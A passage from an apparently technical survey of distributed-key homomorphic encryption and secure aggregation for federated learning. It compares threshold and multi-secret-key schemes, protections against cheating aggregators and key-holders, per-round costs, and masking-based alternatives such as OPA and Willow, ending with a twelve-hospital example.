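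1. Each client signs a hash (a short fingerprint) of its ciphertext, together with the round number.
2. The aggregator sends every key-holder the ciphertexts and the signed hashes.
3. Each key-holder checks the signatures, the round number and the number of different clients, and adds up the ciphertexts itself.
4. It decrypts only the total that it computed, and only one total per round.

The signatures stop the aggregator from inventing clients, and the round number stops replays. The number of clients matters because a total over a few of them can expose one. In another example from *DeTrust-FL*, the aggregator asks for a sum over only three of seven parties. If two of the three collude with it, they can subtract their own updates and recover the third party's update. To protect against c colluding clients, every total needs at least c + 2 contributors.

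Recomputing the sum takes little processing but a lot of traffic. A partial decryption uses only the second part of the total, so each of ten hospitals needs only the second parts of the other nine updates. With the 490-megabyte updates of the earlier example, that is still about 2.2 gigabytes per hospital per round. The aggregator could instead attach a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that it added up exactly the listed ciphertexts and reveal nothing else. Recomputing is simpler when a few well-connected institutions only need a sum.

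Limiting each hospital to one decryption per round does not always stop the aggregator from subtracting a total over nine hospitals from a total over all ten. Suppose the threshold is six out of ten and hospitals 1 and 2 collude with the aggregator. Hospitals 3, 4, 5 and 7 help decrypt the total of all ten, while hospitals 6, 8, 9 and 10 help decrypt a total that omits hospital 7. The two colluders help with both, and the difference is hospital 7's update, although no honest hospital has decrypted twice. Before they decrypt, the honest hospitals can prevent this by comparing the lists of hospitals included in their totals. Raising the threshold to seven would also work against two colluders.

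The protocol without a public key, from the previous section, also avoids this problem because clients compute their decryption values without looking at any ciphertext, so the aggregator has no opportunity to substitute one. The shares of zero also cancel only if the aggregator adds up every upload from the same round. However, the security proof covers only semi-honest parties, and the clients would have to keep the round counter themselves.

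Some systems use functional encryption, in which a decryption key reveals only one chosen function of the encrypted data, such as a sum. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning from Partial Decryption Verifiable Threshold Multi-Client Functional Encryption* (2025) blocks replays by labeling each ciphertext with its round, because ciphertexts with different labels can't be combined. *TAPFed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) spreads the work over several aggregators and tolerates a limited number of malicious ones. Whoever issues the keys must still refuse requests for a sum over a single client, which would reveal that client's data.

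### Key-holders who lie

During joint key generation, a client that publishes its part last can take over the key. In the example, client 1 publishes 6,299, and client 2 should publish 3,831, the public value for its secret, 5. Instead, client 2 publishes 3,831 − 6,299, which is 7,532 modulo 10,000. The two published values then add up to 3,831 modulo 10,000, so everyone encrypts under a key that lets client 2 decrypt alone. Joint decryption can still appear to work if client 2 sees client 1's partial decryption first, because client 2 can subtract it from the correct value, which it already knows, and send the difference.

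Two precautions prevent this. Every client publishes a hash of its value before anyone reveals a value, so no client can choose its value after seeing the others. Each client also proves that it knows the small secret behind its value. The secret behind 7,532 is 5 − 3 = 2, which client 2 can't work out without knowing client 1's share.

A client may also cheat just to cause damage. *VFEFL* (2025) criticises FheFL, in which the server learns only the sum of the clients' masked keys, because a malicious client can ruin decryption by supplying a wrong key.

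Shamir shares need a separate check, because a client could send the others points that don't lie on one line. Feldman's method uses a number g in a group where finding x from gˣ is infeasible for large random x. To share the line 3 + 2,000x, client 1 publishes g³ and g²⁰⁰⁰. Client 2, which received the point 4,003, checks that

g⁴⁰⁰³ = g³ · (g²⁰⁰⁰)².

The basic method is unsafe for RLWE keys, whose coefficients are −1, 0 or 1, because anyone who sees g raised to a coefficient can try all three values until one fits. Pedersen's variant multiplies each published value by a random power of a second number, which hides the exponent.

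Key-holders can also lie at decryption. Partial decryptions are added together, so if client 2 sends 9,014 instead of 8,514, the total decodes to 24 instead of 19. To prevent this, each key-holder proves that it used its real share. *Practically Efficient Secure Computation of Rank-based Statistics Over Distributed Datasets* (2023) gives such a proof for Paillier, where a partial decryption is the ciphertext C raised to a secret power k. With some constants left out, the setup publishes v and vᵏ, and the proof goes as follows.

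1. The key-holder picks a random r and sends Cʳ and vʳ.
2. The checker replies with a random number e.
3. The key-holder sends p = r + e·k.

The checker accepts if Cᵖ = Cʳ·(Cᵏ)ᵉ and vᵖ = vʳ·(vᵏ)ᵉ. A key-holder that used a different k for the ciphertext than for v would almost certainly fail at least one test, and r keeps k hidden. With RLWE, the key-holder must also prove that its noise is small, because otherwise client 2 could pass off its extra 500 as noise.

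To identify a key-holder that lies, the federation needs signed messages, agreement on which ciphertext the key-holders were decrypting, and a public value that ties each key-holder to its share. Refusals are harder to prove, because a key-holder that won't answer looks the same as one whose network has failed.

If decryption requires every key-holder's share, one cheat can halt training until the others make a new key, even if they identify the cheat. If any t of the n key-holders can decrypt and c key-holders cheat, the honest ones can finish alone only if n − c ≥ t, and the updates stay private only if c < t. Both conditions can hold only if most key-holders are honest.

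### A protocol for dishonest clients and servers

*Mario* (Nguyen, Lepoint and Trieu) combines many of these checks in a threshold HE protocol whose key-holders are servers. Each client sends its ciphertext to a leading server and a hash of it to the others. The servers compare hashes, drop any client whose hashes differ, and each add up the ciphertexts. They prove that their partial decryptions are correct and replace any server whose proof fails. Clients accept the result that most servers report. They also compare hashes of the starting model to guard against a server that alters the model to make updates leak more.

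The updates stay private against up to t − 1 malicious servers as long as at least two clients are honest. A correct result requires that fewer than half the servers are malicious. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the same servers stay corrupt throughout, and that a broadcast channel delivers the same message to every server.

In one step of the protocol as written, a server decrypts the sum that the requesting server computed, but in another step it uses the sum it computed itself. Decrypting its own sum is safe, but decrypting the requesting server's sum is safe only if it compares the two first.

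A more serious problem is that the proofs show only that a server followed the decryption formula, and the formula probably leaks. Mario multiplies the ciphertext by the key share and its Lagrange coefficient and adds noise, as in the 2023 scheme that Colin de Verdière and colleagues broke. Its tests used a 54-bit modulus, which is too small for full smudging noise. Replacing a cheating server makes this worse, because the honest servers then decrypt the same total again for a different group, which is what the attack needs. Masks that cancel within the group should help, but the proofs would have to cover them too.

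The checks are also slow. With 1,000 clients and a model of 44,426 weights, aggregation took 0.18 seconds without protection against malicious parties and 11.4 seconds with it, excluding the broadcast channel. Checking the clients' updates as well raised the estimate to 123 seconds.

### Harmful updates that nobody can read

A malicious client may submit a model that always gives the same answer, or multiply its update by 1,000 so that it dominates the average. An aggregator that could read the updates might spot either attack, but encryption hides the updates.

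One remedy is for clients to prove properties of their encrypted updates. Helen (2019), an early system for training linear models jointly, had each party prove that it had computed correctly on encrypted data. In Mario, clients prove that every weight lies within a permitted range. Proving this for a million weights would take one client an estimated 25 minutes.

*PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) lets a federation choose which rules the clients and aggregators must prove they followed. In the encrypted version, each client proves that its ciphertext contains the update it committed to, and that neither any single weight nor the update as a whole is too large. Three aggregators hold the key shares, and all three must take part in decryption. The prototype uses ElGamal, an older additive scheme without noise, which allows simple proofs of correct decryption. A trusted dealer creates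 the shares, which brings back a single point of compromise.

With five clients and a model for MNIST digits, each client took 2.5 seconds to encrypt its update and prove the bounds. The aggregators took 31.3 seconds, and independently checking the saved round took 7.3 seconds. These times exclude key generation and network delays. The leading aggregator sent about 10 megabytes to the three key-holders, roughly enough for each to receive all five submissions and check them before decrypting.

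George and colleagues guarantee that the aggregators process every recorded update exactly once, but not that every submitted update gets recorded, so a server could leave out a hospital's update. They suggest a public append-only log to fix this. Their main threat model also excludes collusion between clients and the server.

Limits on update size don't stop small but harmful updates. George and colleagues also tested a stricter rule that required each client to prove that its model performed well enough on the client's own data. In two of the 100 rounds, 20% of clients submitted a model that always predicted the digit 0. Final accuracy was 49.4% with the rule and 33.1% without it. But the server could read the updates in that test, so the result is weak evidence of how well the encrypted version resists poisoning.

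The alternative is to analyse the updates under encryption. Rahulamathavan and colleagues' FheFL gives suspicious updates less weight, but it assumes a semi-honest server and at most 20% attackers. Kasyap and colleagues' PRoVeFL uses several key-holding servers and is designed to tolerate malicious ones as long as one server is honest.

PRoVeFL's servers create an encrypted random number r that none of them knows, and each client multiplies its update by r under encryption. For Krum, a rule that selects the update closest to the others, the servers compute the squared distances between updates, multiplied by r², and decrypt the results. Multiplying every distance by r² doesn't change their order, so the servers pick the same update they would pick from the unmultiplied distances. A peer server checks each result against commitments that the clients published, and aborts if the result doesn't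 match.

The commitments reveal the weights that the encryption is meant to hide. For every weight u, the client publishes gᵘ, where g is public. If u is a 16-bit integer, anyone can compute all 65,536 possible values of gᵘ and look up every client's weights without a key. Kasyap and colleagues rely on the difficulty of finding u from gᵘ, but this is difficult only when u comes from a very large range. Multiplying each commitment by a random factor, as Pedersen commitments do, would hide the weights, but the checks would need to be redesigned.

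Even if the commitments were repaired, r would still be a weak point. A server that colludes with two clients knows the true difference between their updates and can estimate r by dividing the masked difference by the true one. Kasyap and colleagues add random amounts to prevent this, but these must be too small to change the order of the results, so the server can still estimate r closely. The published steps also put decryption before the check, so a server that submitted the wrong ciphertext could see the result before the others abort.

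In tests with 100 clients, 100,000 weights and two servers, enforcing a simple size limit took 0.18 seconds per client and about 1.5 seconds per server, but Krum needed 13 gigabytes of traffic. Kasyap and colleagues count verification work as independent of the number of clients, but their Krum check runs on every pair of clients for every weight, or 495 million times per round at this scale. At a millisecond each, these checks would take one processor core nearly six days.

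| System | Who holds the key shares | Intended guarantees | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mario, by Nguyen and colleagues | Several servers, any t of which can decrypt | Private updates with up to t − 1 malicious servers; correct totals if most servers are honest | A reliable broadcast channel; partial decryptions that don't leak the key |
| PRoVeFL, by Kasyap and colleagues | Two or more servers, all needed | Private updates and checked totals if one server is honest | That commitments and masked results reveal nothing, which fails as published |
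| PoCoFL's encrypted version, by George and colleagues | Three aggregators, all needed | Bounded updates; correct totals over the recorded updates | An honest dealer; a complete record; no collusion between clients and the server |

All three systems use proofs or commitments that a large quantum computer could break. Forging a proof later would not change a round that has already finished. PoCoFL's prototype has a bigger problem because it encrypts the updates with ElGamal, which such a computer could also break. Anyone who saved the ciphertexts could then read the updates.

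## What do these designs cost in each training round?

Even without proofs against cheating, a distributed key adds work to every round, and it changes decryption most. Splitting the key makes little difference to setup, where each client exchanges a few polynomials, or to adding the ciphertexts. A client with a copy of a shared key downloads the total and decrypts it alone. In threshold HE, every client downloads part of the total, computes a partial decryption, adds smudging noise, uploads the result and waits for the others. This adds one exchange of messages to each round. The noise also requires larger ciphertexts, which are the main reason encryption slows down.

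### Where the time goes

A September 2026 benchmark by Morona-Mínguez and colleagues times these steps separately, comparing threshold BFV and CKKS with the multi-secret-key protocol, in which clients encrypt under their own keys and later subtract their own noise. It uses a security parameter of λ = 128 and 32 clients, each with a random update of 16,384,000 weights, and runs on one thread of a server processor.

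| | Threshold BFV | Threshold CKKS | Multi-secret-key BFV | Multi-secret-key CKKS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring size n | 8,192 | 8,192 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Modulus | 120 bits | 120 bits | 42 bits | 42 bits |
| Precision | 20 bits | 20 bits | 21 bits | 30 bits |
| Setup, per client | 2.2 ms | 1.8 ms | 14.1 ms | 14.8 ms |
| Encryption, per client | 6.45 s | 12.61 s | 2.56 s | 2.53 s |
| Aggregation | 2.44 s | 3.13 s | 1.42 s | 1.43 s |
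| Joint decryption | 28.76 s | 37.29 s | 2.13 s | 2.34 s |
| Total without setup | 37.65 s | 53.03 s | 6.12 s | 6.35 s |

Joint decryption takes 76% of the total time for threshold BFV and 70% for threshold CKKS. It accounts for about 27 seconds of the 32-second difference between threshold BFV and the multi-secret-key version. For this step, each client draws 16 million smudging values of up to about 92 bits, which is too long for a 64-bit machine word.

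The totals add one client's computing time to the aggregator's and exclude network time. The aggregator's time grows in proportion to the number of clients, but each client's encryption time stays the same. The blocks of weights can be decrypted in parallel, so a hospital with 16 free processor cores could probably cut decryption from 29 seconds to a few.

The benchmark does not report times for a single shared key. Those times should be much closer to the multi-secret-key figures than to the threshold ones, because a shared key needs no smudging noise as long as only the clients see the decrypted totals, and a modulus of about 45 bits is enough. In 2023, Jin and colleagues compared a single key with threshold HE by running FedAvg with each at matching precision. They kept the single key as FedML-HE's default and listed faster threshold HE as future work. Their threshold version had only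 two parties, and the test predates the 2024 key-recovery attacks, so it is a poor guide to threshold HE's overhead today.

### What one client sends

In all these designs each coefficient of a polynomial carries one weight, so the size of an upload depends only on the modulus and on how many polynomials the client sends per block. A threshold BFV ciphertext has two:

16,384,000 × 2 × 120 bits ≈ 492 megabytes.

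The multi-secret-key protocol sends one polynomial per block, because every client can compute the other from a seed:

16,384,000 × 42 bits ≈ 86 megabytes.

The same weights take 65.5 megabytes as ordinary 32-bit numbers. Partial decryptions add one more polynomial per block in either design. The last row of the next table is based on a rate of 15.6 megabytes per second, which Jin and colleagues used for a link between data centres in the western United States and northern Europe.

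| | Shared-key BFV | Threshold BFV | Multi-secret-key BFV | Unencrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 184 MB | 492 MB | 86 MB | 65.5 MB |
| Partial decryption | none | 246 MB | 86 MB | none |
| Total upload per round | 184 MB | 737 MB | 172 MB | 65.5 MB |
| Upload time | 12 s | 47 s | 11 s | 4 s |

The multi-secret-key protocol sends slightly less data than the shared-key system described at the start, yet an aggregator that colludes with some clients learns only the sum of the honest clients' updates. This protects the honest clients as long as there are at least two of them. The size comparison is slightly unfair to the shared-key system, because its clients could also encrypt under the secret key and send a seed in place of the second polynomial, which would roughly halve their 184 megabytes.

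All these figures apply only if the software packs its bits tightly. The benchmark split every coefficient into two pieces, even at 42 bits. A program that sent each piece as a 64-bit word would upload 524 megabytes for a threshold update and 262 for a multi-secret-key one, and would lose most of the advantage.

The gap between the two designs also depends on precision. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues estimate the ratio of ciphertext sizes as

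R = 2 × (log₂ B_threshold + log₂ C) / (log₂ B_multi + log₂ C),

where each B is the largest noise at decryption and log₂ C is roughly the precision in bits. With 32 clients and n = 8,192, the two noise terms are about 97 and 9 bits. The factor of 2 comes from sending one polynomial where threshold HE sends two.

| Precision | Threshold ciphertexts are larger by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 5 bits | 13–16 |
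| 10 bits | 10–12 |
| 20 bits | about 8 |
| 32–64 bits | 4.3–6.3 |
| 128 bits | about 3.3 |

The noise adds a fixed overhead, so it matters less as the message grows. In the upload example, the factor is only 5.7 because BFV's usual rounding rule enlarges the smaller modulus.

Someone also has to collect the partial decryptions. If the aggregator does, it can read the model. If one client does, it downloads 31 sets, which total 2.7 gigabytes in the multi-secret-key protocol and 7.6 gigabytes in threshold BFV. The clients could take turns. With public-key switching, no client has to download all 31 sets, because the aggregator adds the partial decryptions while they are still encrypted. But switching doubles their size, so a threshold client would upload 983 megabytes per round.

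In threshold schemes, clients can't start decrypting until the aggregator has the total, so the slowest client can delay each round twice. With multi-secret-key schemes, clients can avoid the second wait by sending their decryption values along with their updates.

### BFV or CKKS?

At the precision a model needs, threshold BFV and threshold CKKS take almost the same modulus, although Checri and colleagues expected large smudging noise to ruin the precision of threshold CKKS. If B is the final noise and t is the number of distinct values the result should have, BFV needs a modulus above 2tB + t², and CKKS needs about 2tB + 2B for the same precision. The two differ noticeably only once t gets close to 2B. In threshold HE, that happens at about 98 bits of precision, far more than a model needs. In the multi-secret-key protocol, it happens at about 10 bits, and at 21 bits the CKKS modulus is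 already ten bits shorter.

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues first made this argument at a 2024 conference, in a study they posted online in 2026. They timed both threshold schemes on 1,638,400 weights. With 16 clients and 45 bits of precision, the two schemes used the same modulus and a round took 3.9 seconds. With 32 clients and 60 bits, BFV took 8.7 seconds and CKKS took 8.0. That difference deserves little weight because the tests used moduli of 240 to 300 bits, while the study's own noise bound requires about 160 bits at most, and by that bound the schemes should be equally fast.

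The 2026 benchmark reversed the order, with threshold CKKS taking 41% longer than threshold BFV at the same modulus. This was largely because the software had to encode weights at a 118-bit scale, which again doesn't fit in a machine word. The multi-secret-key version slowed down similarly when CKKS ran at 80 bits of precision, with decryption taking 13 seconds. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues attribute this to their implementation, and a better one might close the gap. For now, threshold CKKS uses the same amount of traffic as threshold BFV but takes longer. In the multi-secret-key protocol, the two schemes are about equally fast, and CKKS gives nine more bits of precision for the same upload.

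Few models need those bits. When Jin and colleagues trained a small image network with CKKS, accuracy matched unencrypted training at every scale from 33 bits up. At 14 and 20 bits, the difference ranged from −1.85 to +0.32 percentage points.

### Packing more into each ciphertext

In the same test, putting 4,096 weights in each ciphertext instead of 1,024 cut the encrypted model from 407 to 103 megabytes and the computing time from 7.8 to 1.9 seconds.

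Packing helps only when there are enough values to pack. A linear model with 101 weights took up 266 kilobytes when encrypted, 240 times its plain size. The overhead is extreme in Ayli and Harris's design because the wireless devices exchange very little data per round and also renew their part of the public key each time. Each device sends four polynomials per round, and the traffic is about 13,600 times larger than the data at n = 4,096 and 55,800 times larger at n = 8,192.

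CKKS libraries usually fit only n/2 model weights into a ciphertext because their encoding also supports multiplication. A federation that only adds ciphertexts can fill all n coefficients, as Morona-Mínguez and colleagues do. FedML-HE and pFedCKKS multiply on the server to weight each client's update. NVIDIA FLARE avoids this by having clients scale their own updates before encrypting. This is faster, but each client then learns its weight in the average, which some federations may want to keep from it.

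Several weights can share one coefficient. Meng and Lyu (2025), in *FedBit*, round each weight to a few bits and place the rounded weights side by side, with spare bits between them to catch carries. If U clients each send weights of β bits, the number of spare bits δ has to satisfy

U × (2^β − 1) < 2^(β+δ).

With 32 clients and 15-bit weights, five spare bits are enough, so each weight takes a 20-bit slot. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, FedBit used 357 megabytes of traffic per client per round, compared with 1,527 for ordinary CKKS and 487 for PACK, an earlier packing method.

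FedBit packs weights under a shared key, but packing should help threshold HE more, because one draw of smudging noise could cover several weights. Five 20-bit slots make a 100-bit message. With 2⁹⁷ of noise, BFV would need a modulus of about 201 bits, which is within the 218-bit limit for n = 8,192. The update and its partial decryption would then take about 247 megabytes instead of 737, and each client would draw a fifth as many noise values. These figures are calculated, and nobody in these comparisons has timed this approach. BFV would not help the multi-secret-key protocol, which has too little noise to spread across weights.

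Hybrid encryption shrinks only the upload. In *A Privacy-Centric Approach* (2025), clients encrypt their weights with a compact conventional cipher, and the server converts them to CKKS. Each client uploaded 1.05 megabytes but downloaded 16.8 megabytes for the encrypted average of the weights. With a distributed key, the partial decryptions would also stay large.

### Encrypting only the sensitive weights

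FedML-HE can leave most of the update unencrypted. Before training, each client scores each weight by how strongly its gradient responds to a change in the training label. The aggregator combines these scores under encryption, and the clients then encrypt only the highest-scoring fraction of the weights. For a Vision Transformer, an image model with 86 million weights, encrypting everything took 112.5 seconds and produced 5.35 gigabytes. Encrypting 10% took 30.9 seconds and produced 844 megabytes. With no encryption, it took 17.7 seconds and produced 330 megabytes.

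The privacy of the other 90% is much less certain. In a test by Jin and colleagues on a small image network, encrypting the most sensitive 10% of the weights stopped one gradient-inversion attack, but when the weights were chosen at random, 42.5% had to be encrypted. Xue, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *DictPFL*, ran an inversion attack on FedML-HE with only 30% of the gradients unencrypted and recovered images up to 23% similar to the originals. They also point out that FedML-HE scores the weights once, before training, although the weights that matter for privacy change during training.

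Jin and colleagues calculate that encrypting the most sensitive fraction p of the weights reduces the privacy loss to (1 − p)² of what it would be without encryption. The formula assumes that clients add random noise to every weight they leave unencrypted, and that sensitivities are spread evenly. Even under these assumptions, encrypting 10% of the weights leaves 81% of the loss, and encrypting the 30% they recommend leaves 49%. *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning* (2025) calls the evidence for selective encryption almost entirely empirical.

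The cascade attack on first-layer gradients exploits weights left unencrypted. If only one photograph activates a neuron, each of that neuron's unencrypted weights reveals one pixel, up to a common brightness factor. Jin and colleagues recommend encrypting the first and last layers in full, which would block this particular attack.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *SenseCrypt* that when clients have different hardware, having them all encrypt the same selection of weights makes slow devices fall further behind. *SenseCrypt* therefore lets each client encrypt an amount it can manage.

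Selective encryption fits badly with a distributed key. If a federation splits its key because it distrusts the aggregator, selective encryption would still show the aggregator 70% to 90% of every update. The federation also has much less reason to encrypt selectively when a fully encrypted update is only 86 megabytes.

### Training fewer weights

Sending a smaller update saves more, and everything sent is still encrypted. LoRA, a method for fine-tuning an already trained model, keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a matrix of 768 × 768 weights, the adapter is the product of a 768 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 768 one, so the client sends 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. Jin and colleagues cut the traffic for BERT, a language model with 109 million weights, from 6.78 gigabytes to under 17 megabytes this way. *FedShield-LLM* (2025) gives an example in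 which adapters reduce the upload from 1,200 to 120 megabytes before encryption. Encryption there took about 15 seconds per client, and decryption took less than one second.

In *HE-OFT*, each client trains half of its adapter together with a final linear layer, but its encrypted upload contains only the change in that layer. With 768 features and ten classes, the change is 7,680 numbers, which would fit in a single 246-kilobyte threshold ciphertext.

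DictPFL replaces each trainable matrix with W₀ + D·T, where W₀ is the starting matrix, D is a small, fixed "dictionary" that all clients hold, and T is a table that they train. The clients encrypt and send only the updates to T, and they skip entries that have stopped changing. All of them must skip the same entries, because the aggregator adds packed ciphertexts position by position and can't realign them. They therefore choose which entries to skip using the last few rounds' global gradients, which every client already has. Xue and colleagues report 402 to 748 times less traffic and 28 to 65 times faster training than with full-model encryption. They also report that training took less than twice as long as it did without encryption.

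DictPFL uses a shared key, but it saves by sending fewer ciphertexts, so the saving should carry over to threshold keys. A 400-fold cut would reduce a threshold client's 737 megabytes to about 2, and its 29 seconds of decryption to less than a tenth of a second. DictPFL builds its dictionary D from the starting weights, so it probably suits fine-tuning better than training from scratch.

### Preparing early and using faster hardware

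A client's processor is often mostly idle while its graphics card trains the model. In the multi-secret-key protocol, the client can use that time to generate the common polynomials and compute its decryption values. The benchmark didn't include this precomputation, so the 6-second totals could fall further. Threshold clients can prepare less, because they can't multiply by the key share until they have the encrypted total. But if they can store about 246 megabytes per round, they can draw the smudging noise in advance, which would remove much of the wait.

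Meng and Lyu moved encryption and decryption to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure. Encryption fell from 51.9% of a CIFAR-10 round to 4.5%, and the round shortened from 21.3 to 9.3 seconds. According to their description, the accelerator computes a masking term, a·s + e, and reuses it. If it uses the same term for two blocks of weights, that would be as unsafe as reusing a polynomial in the multi-secret-key protocol. A safe version needs a fresh polynomial a for every block, which would reduce the speedup. Faster chips also don't reduce network traffic.

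### When the overhead matters

In *Understanding the Resource Cost of Fully Homomorphic Encryption in Quantum Federated Learning* (2026), 20 clients trained an ordinary image network for 20 rounds. The run took 205.9 minutes without homomorphic encryption and 239.0 minutes with it, 16% longer, mostly because aggregation was slower.

The benchmark model gives similar results for distributed keys. On the 15.6-megabyte link, computation and uploads add about 85 seconds per round with threshold BFV and 17 seconds with the multi-secret-key protocol. If the hospitals train locally for ten minutes per round, that adds 14% or 3% to the training time. If they send gradients after every five-second training step, encryption takes most of the time in either design, and training for longer between rounds would help more than changing the scheme. Over a fast local network, uploads add little time, and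 the 29 seconds of decryption is again the largest delay with threshold HE.

Jin and colleagues needed 3.6 hours and 417 gigabytes to fully encrypt Llama 2, a language model with 6.74 billion weights, with a single key. At the benchmark's settings, a threshold client would upload about 303 gigabytes per round, which would take more than five hours on the same link. Even unencrypted, the model is 13.5 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A federation fine-tuning a model of this size will almost certainly have to send adapters, whichever key design it uses.

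## Which arrangement suits which kind of federation?

Pairwise masking is a simpler way than homomorphic encryption to add up private updates. Each client hides its update by adding random numbers that cancel when the aggregator sums all the uploads. A masked update is only a little larger than a plain one. With 16-bit weights and 32 clients, the total fits in 21 bits, so each masked weight takes 21 bits instead of 16. The 16,384,000-weight update from the cost comparison would take 43 megabytes, half the size of the most compact HE upload.

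### Masks that cancel

Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published the standard version of secure aggregation in 2017. Every pair of clients agrees on a secret seed and expands it into a mask as long as the update. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the updates are summed.

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Sum modulo 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
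| Update | 12 | 7 | 9 | 28 |
| Mask for clients 1 and 2 | +4,310 | −4,310 | | 0 |
| Mask for clients 1 and 3 | +2,850 | | −2,850 | 0 |
| Mask for clients 2 and 3 | | +7,125 | −7,125 | 0 |
| Upload | 7,172 | 2,822 | 34 | 28 |

If client 3 crashes before uploading, the aggregator has 7,172 + 2,822 = 9,994, which still contains client 3's two masks. To allow for this, each client gives the others Shamir shares of the secret used to derive its seeds beforehand. Any t clients can then send their shares of client 3's secret to the aggregator, which recomputes the masks, 2,850 and 7,125, and subtracts them to get 19.

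Recovering a missing client's masks can expose its update if the client was only slow. If client 3's upload of 34 arrives after the aggregator has learned its masks, the aggregator can compute 34 + 2,850 + 7,125 = 9 modulo 10,000, which is client 3's update. To prevent this, each client also adds a second, personal mask and shares its seed in the same way. For each client, the others reveal the pairwise secret if it dropped out or the personal seed if it uploaded, but never both.

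Pairwise masking also distributes a secret, and an aggregator that colludes with t clients can unmask any client's update. The main difference from homomorphic encryption is that the aggregator sees the total in plaintext.

The work grows quickly with the number of clients. In a round with 1,000 clients, each client expands 999 masks, all as long as the whole update. If 100 clients drop out, the server has to regenerate 90,000 masks. In *OPA*, Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou (2024) count eight rounds of messages in the 2017 protocol, and ten if the clients sign the list of who is online so that the server can't misreport it. Several later protocols reduce this work. According to *DisAgg* (2026), LightSecAgg lets the server rebuild the sum of the surviving clients' masks directly, and Flamingo reuses one setup across many rounds and has a small committee do the unmasking.

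*One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025) combines pairwise masks with multi-key CKKS for small devices such as the Raspberry Pi. Each client sends one message, about 12 times the size of its plain update, and the scheme tolerates collusion between the server and all but two of the clients. Because there is no later step for removing a missing client's masks, every client that starts a round probably has to finish it.

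### One message from each phone

OPA (One-shot Private Aggregation) avoids pairing clients. Each client draws a short seed, expands it into a mask, and uploads the masked update. It also splits the seed into Shamir shares, encrypts them, and sends them through the server to a small committee of other clients, which changes each round.

The method relies on a generator for which the sum of two masks is the mask of the summed seeds. Multiplying by a public number, such as 1,234, has this property. Suppose client 1 has the value 12 and seed 3, and client 2 has the value 7 and seed 5. Client 1 uploads 12 + 3,702 = 3,714 and client 2 uploads 7 + 6,170 = 6,177, which add up to 9,891. Each committee member adds the seed shares it received and sends the server the result. From these results the server recovers the sum of the seeds, 8, without learning either seed. It then subtracts 8 × 1,234 = 9,872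 from 9,891 to get 19, the sum of the clients' values. Real versions also round the masks so that nobody can recover a seed from its mask.

The committee's work doesn't depend on the size of the model, and a client that drops out is left out of the sum. Committee members can also drop out, as long as the fraction that drop out and the fraction that are corrupt add up to less than a third. With 1,000 clients, Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou measured 0.31 seconds of server computation.

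A dishonest server could ask half the committee for the total of one set of clients and the other half for the same total without one client, then subtract to recover that client's update. OPA blocks this with a high threshold. Suppose a committee of 100 has up to 20 corrupt members and the server needs 61 answers to compute a total. Two totals would take 122 answers, but the 80 honest members answer once each and the 20 corrupt ones at most twice, which gives 120. The threshold must exceed (m + c)/2 for m members of whom c are corrupt. By the same rule, ten hospitals with two colluders needed a threshold of seven, not six.

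Willow, a design from about the same time, gives its committee a threshold HE key. Each phone encrypts its update with its own one-time key, then encrypts that short key under the committee's public key. The updates are encrypted with a scheme in which adding ciphertexts adds both the messages and the keys. The server adds up each set of ciphertexts, the committee jointly decrypts the sum of the one-time keys, and the server uses that sum to decrypt the total update. The resource-intensive threshold decryption then applies to a short key instead of millions of weights, and the smudging noise no longer enlarges the encrypted update.

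Willow's fixed committee has to check that the server added up the ciphertexts correctly, so its total work grows in proportion to the number of clients. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) points out this limitation, which OPA shares, and replaces the check with a proof of under 60 kilobytes that a committee member can verify in less than a second for 8 million clients. It also closes a gap in Willow's security proof by requiring a stronger property of the proofs that clients attach to their ciphertexts. Without that property, an attacker might submit a ciphertext derived from an honest client's.

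*DisAgg* splits each whole update among a small committee of clients, who add up the pieces they receive. This avoids the special generator, but the committee's traffic grows with the size of the model.

### Trusting a chip maker

A server can also add up updates inside trusted hardware, a processor that runs a program in memory the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip signs a statement identifying the program it is running. A phone checks the signature against the chip maker's key, then encrypts its update to a key that exists only inside that program. The program can average the updates, add noise for differential privacy and release only the result.

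Google Research's October 2026 post *Toward provably private learning from federated data* announced a federated-learning system of this kind. The system moves computation from phones to the server to improve speed and accuracy and to let a wider range of devices take part. Outsiders can verify its privacy guarantees.

This again relies on a single key, now held inside a chip. Users have to trust the chip maker, the program and the people who physically control the server, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such processors by measuring timings or tapping the memory. Google also works on HE. *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* (Kun, 2026) contrasts hardware-based protection with HE, whose guarantees are purely cryptographic.

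### A dozen hospitals

Suppose twelve hospitals average their model weights through a cloud company. Each has a permanent server, so the hospitals can hold the shares themselves.

If each of the twelve hospitals is reachable 95% of the time, all twelve are present in only 54% of rounds. The hospitals can reduce the effect of absences by repeating the multi-secret-key protocol's quick setup in every round, after local training, with whichever hospitals are ready. Each hospital then has to stay online only for the upload and the decryption, which take about a minute.

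The cloud company should not see the model. Standard definitions of private aggregation, however, assume that the aggregator sees the result. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues trace this assumption to early work on sensor networks, where a third party collected the total and the sensors got nothing back. In federated learning, the clients need the result.

The plausible collusion is between the cloud company and one or two hospitals, perhaps because one of them hosts the server or because somebody stole a machine. The multi-secret-key protocol is the natural choice here because it withstands that collusion and hides the total from the server.

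The hospitals would need threshold HE instead if they often dropped out mid-round, or if the server had to compute more than a weighted sum. They would then have to mask their partial decryptions and upload more than four times as much data. If any eight of the twelve hospitals can decrypt together, too few will be available in about one round in 5,400. Eight is also the lowest threshold that prevents the subtraction trick when three hospitals collude.

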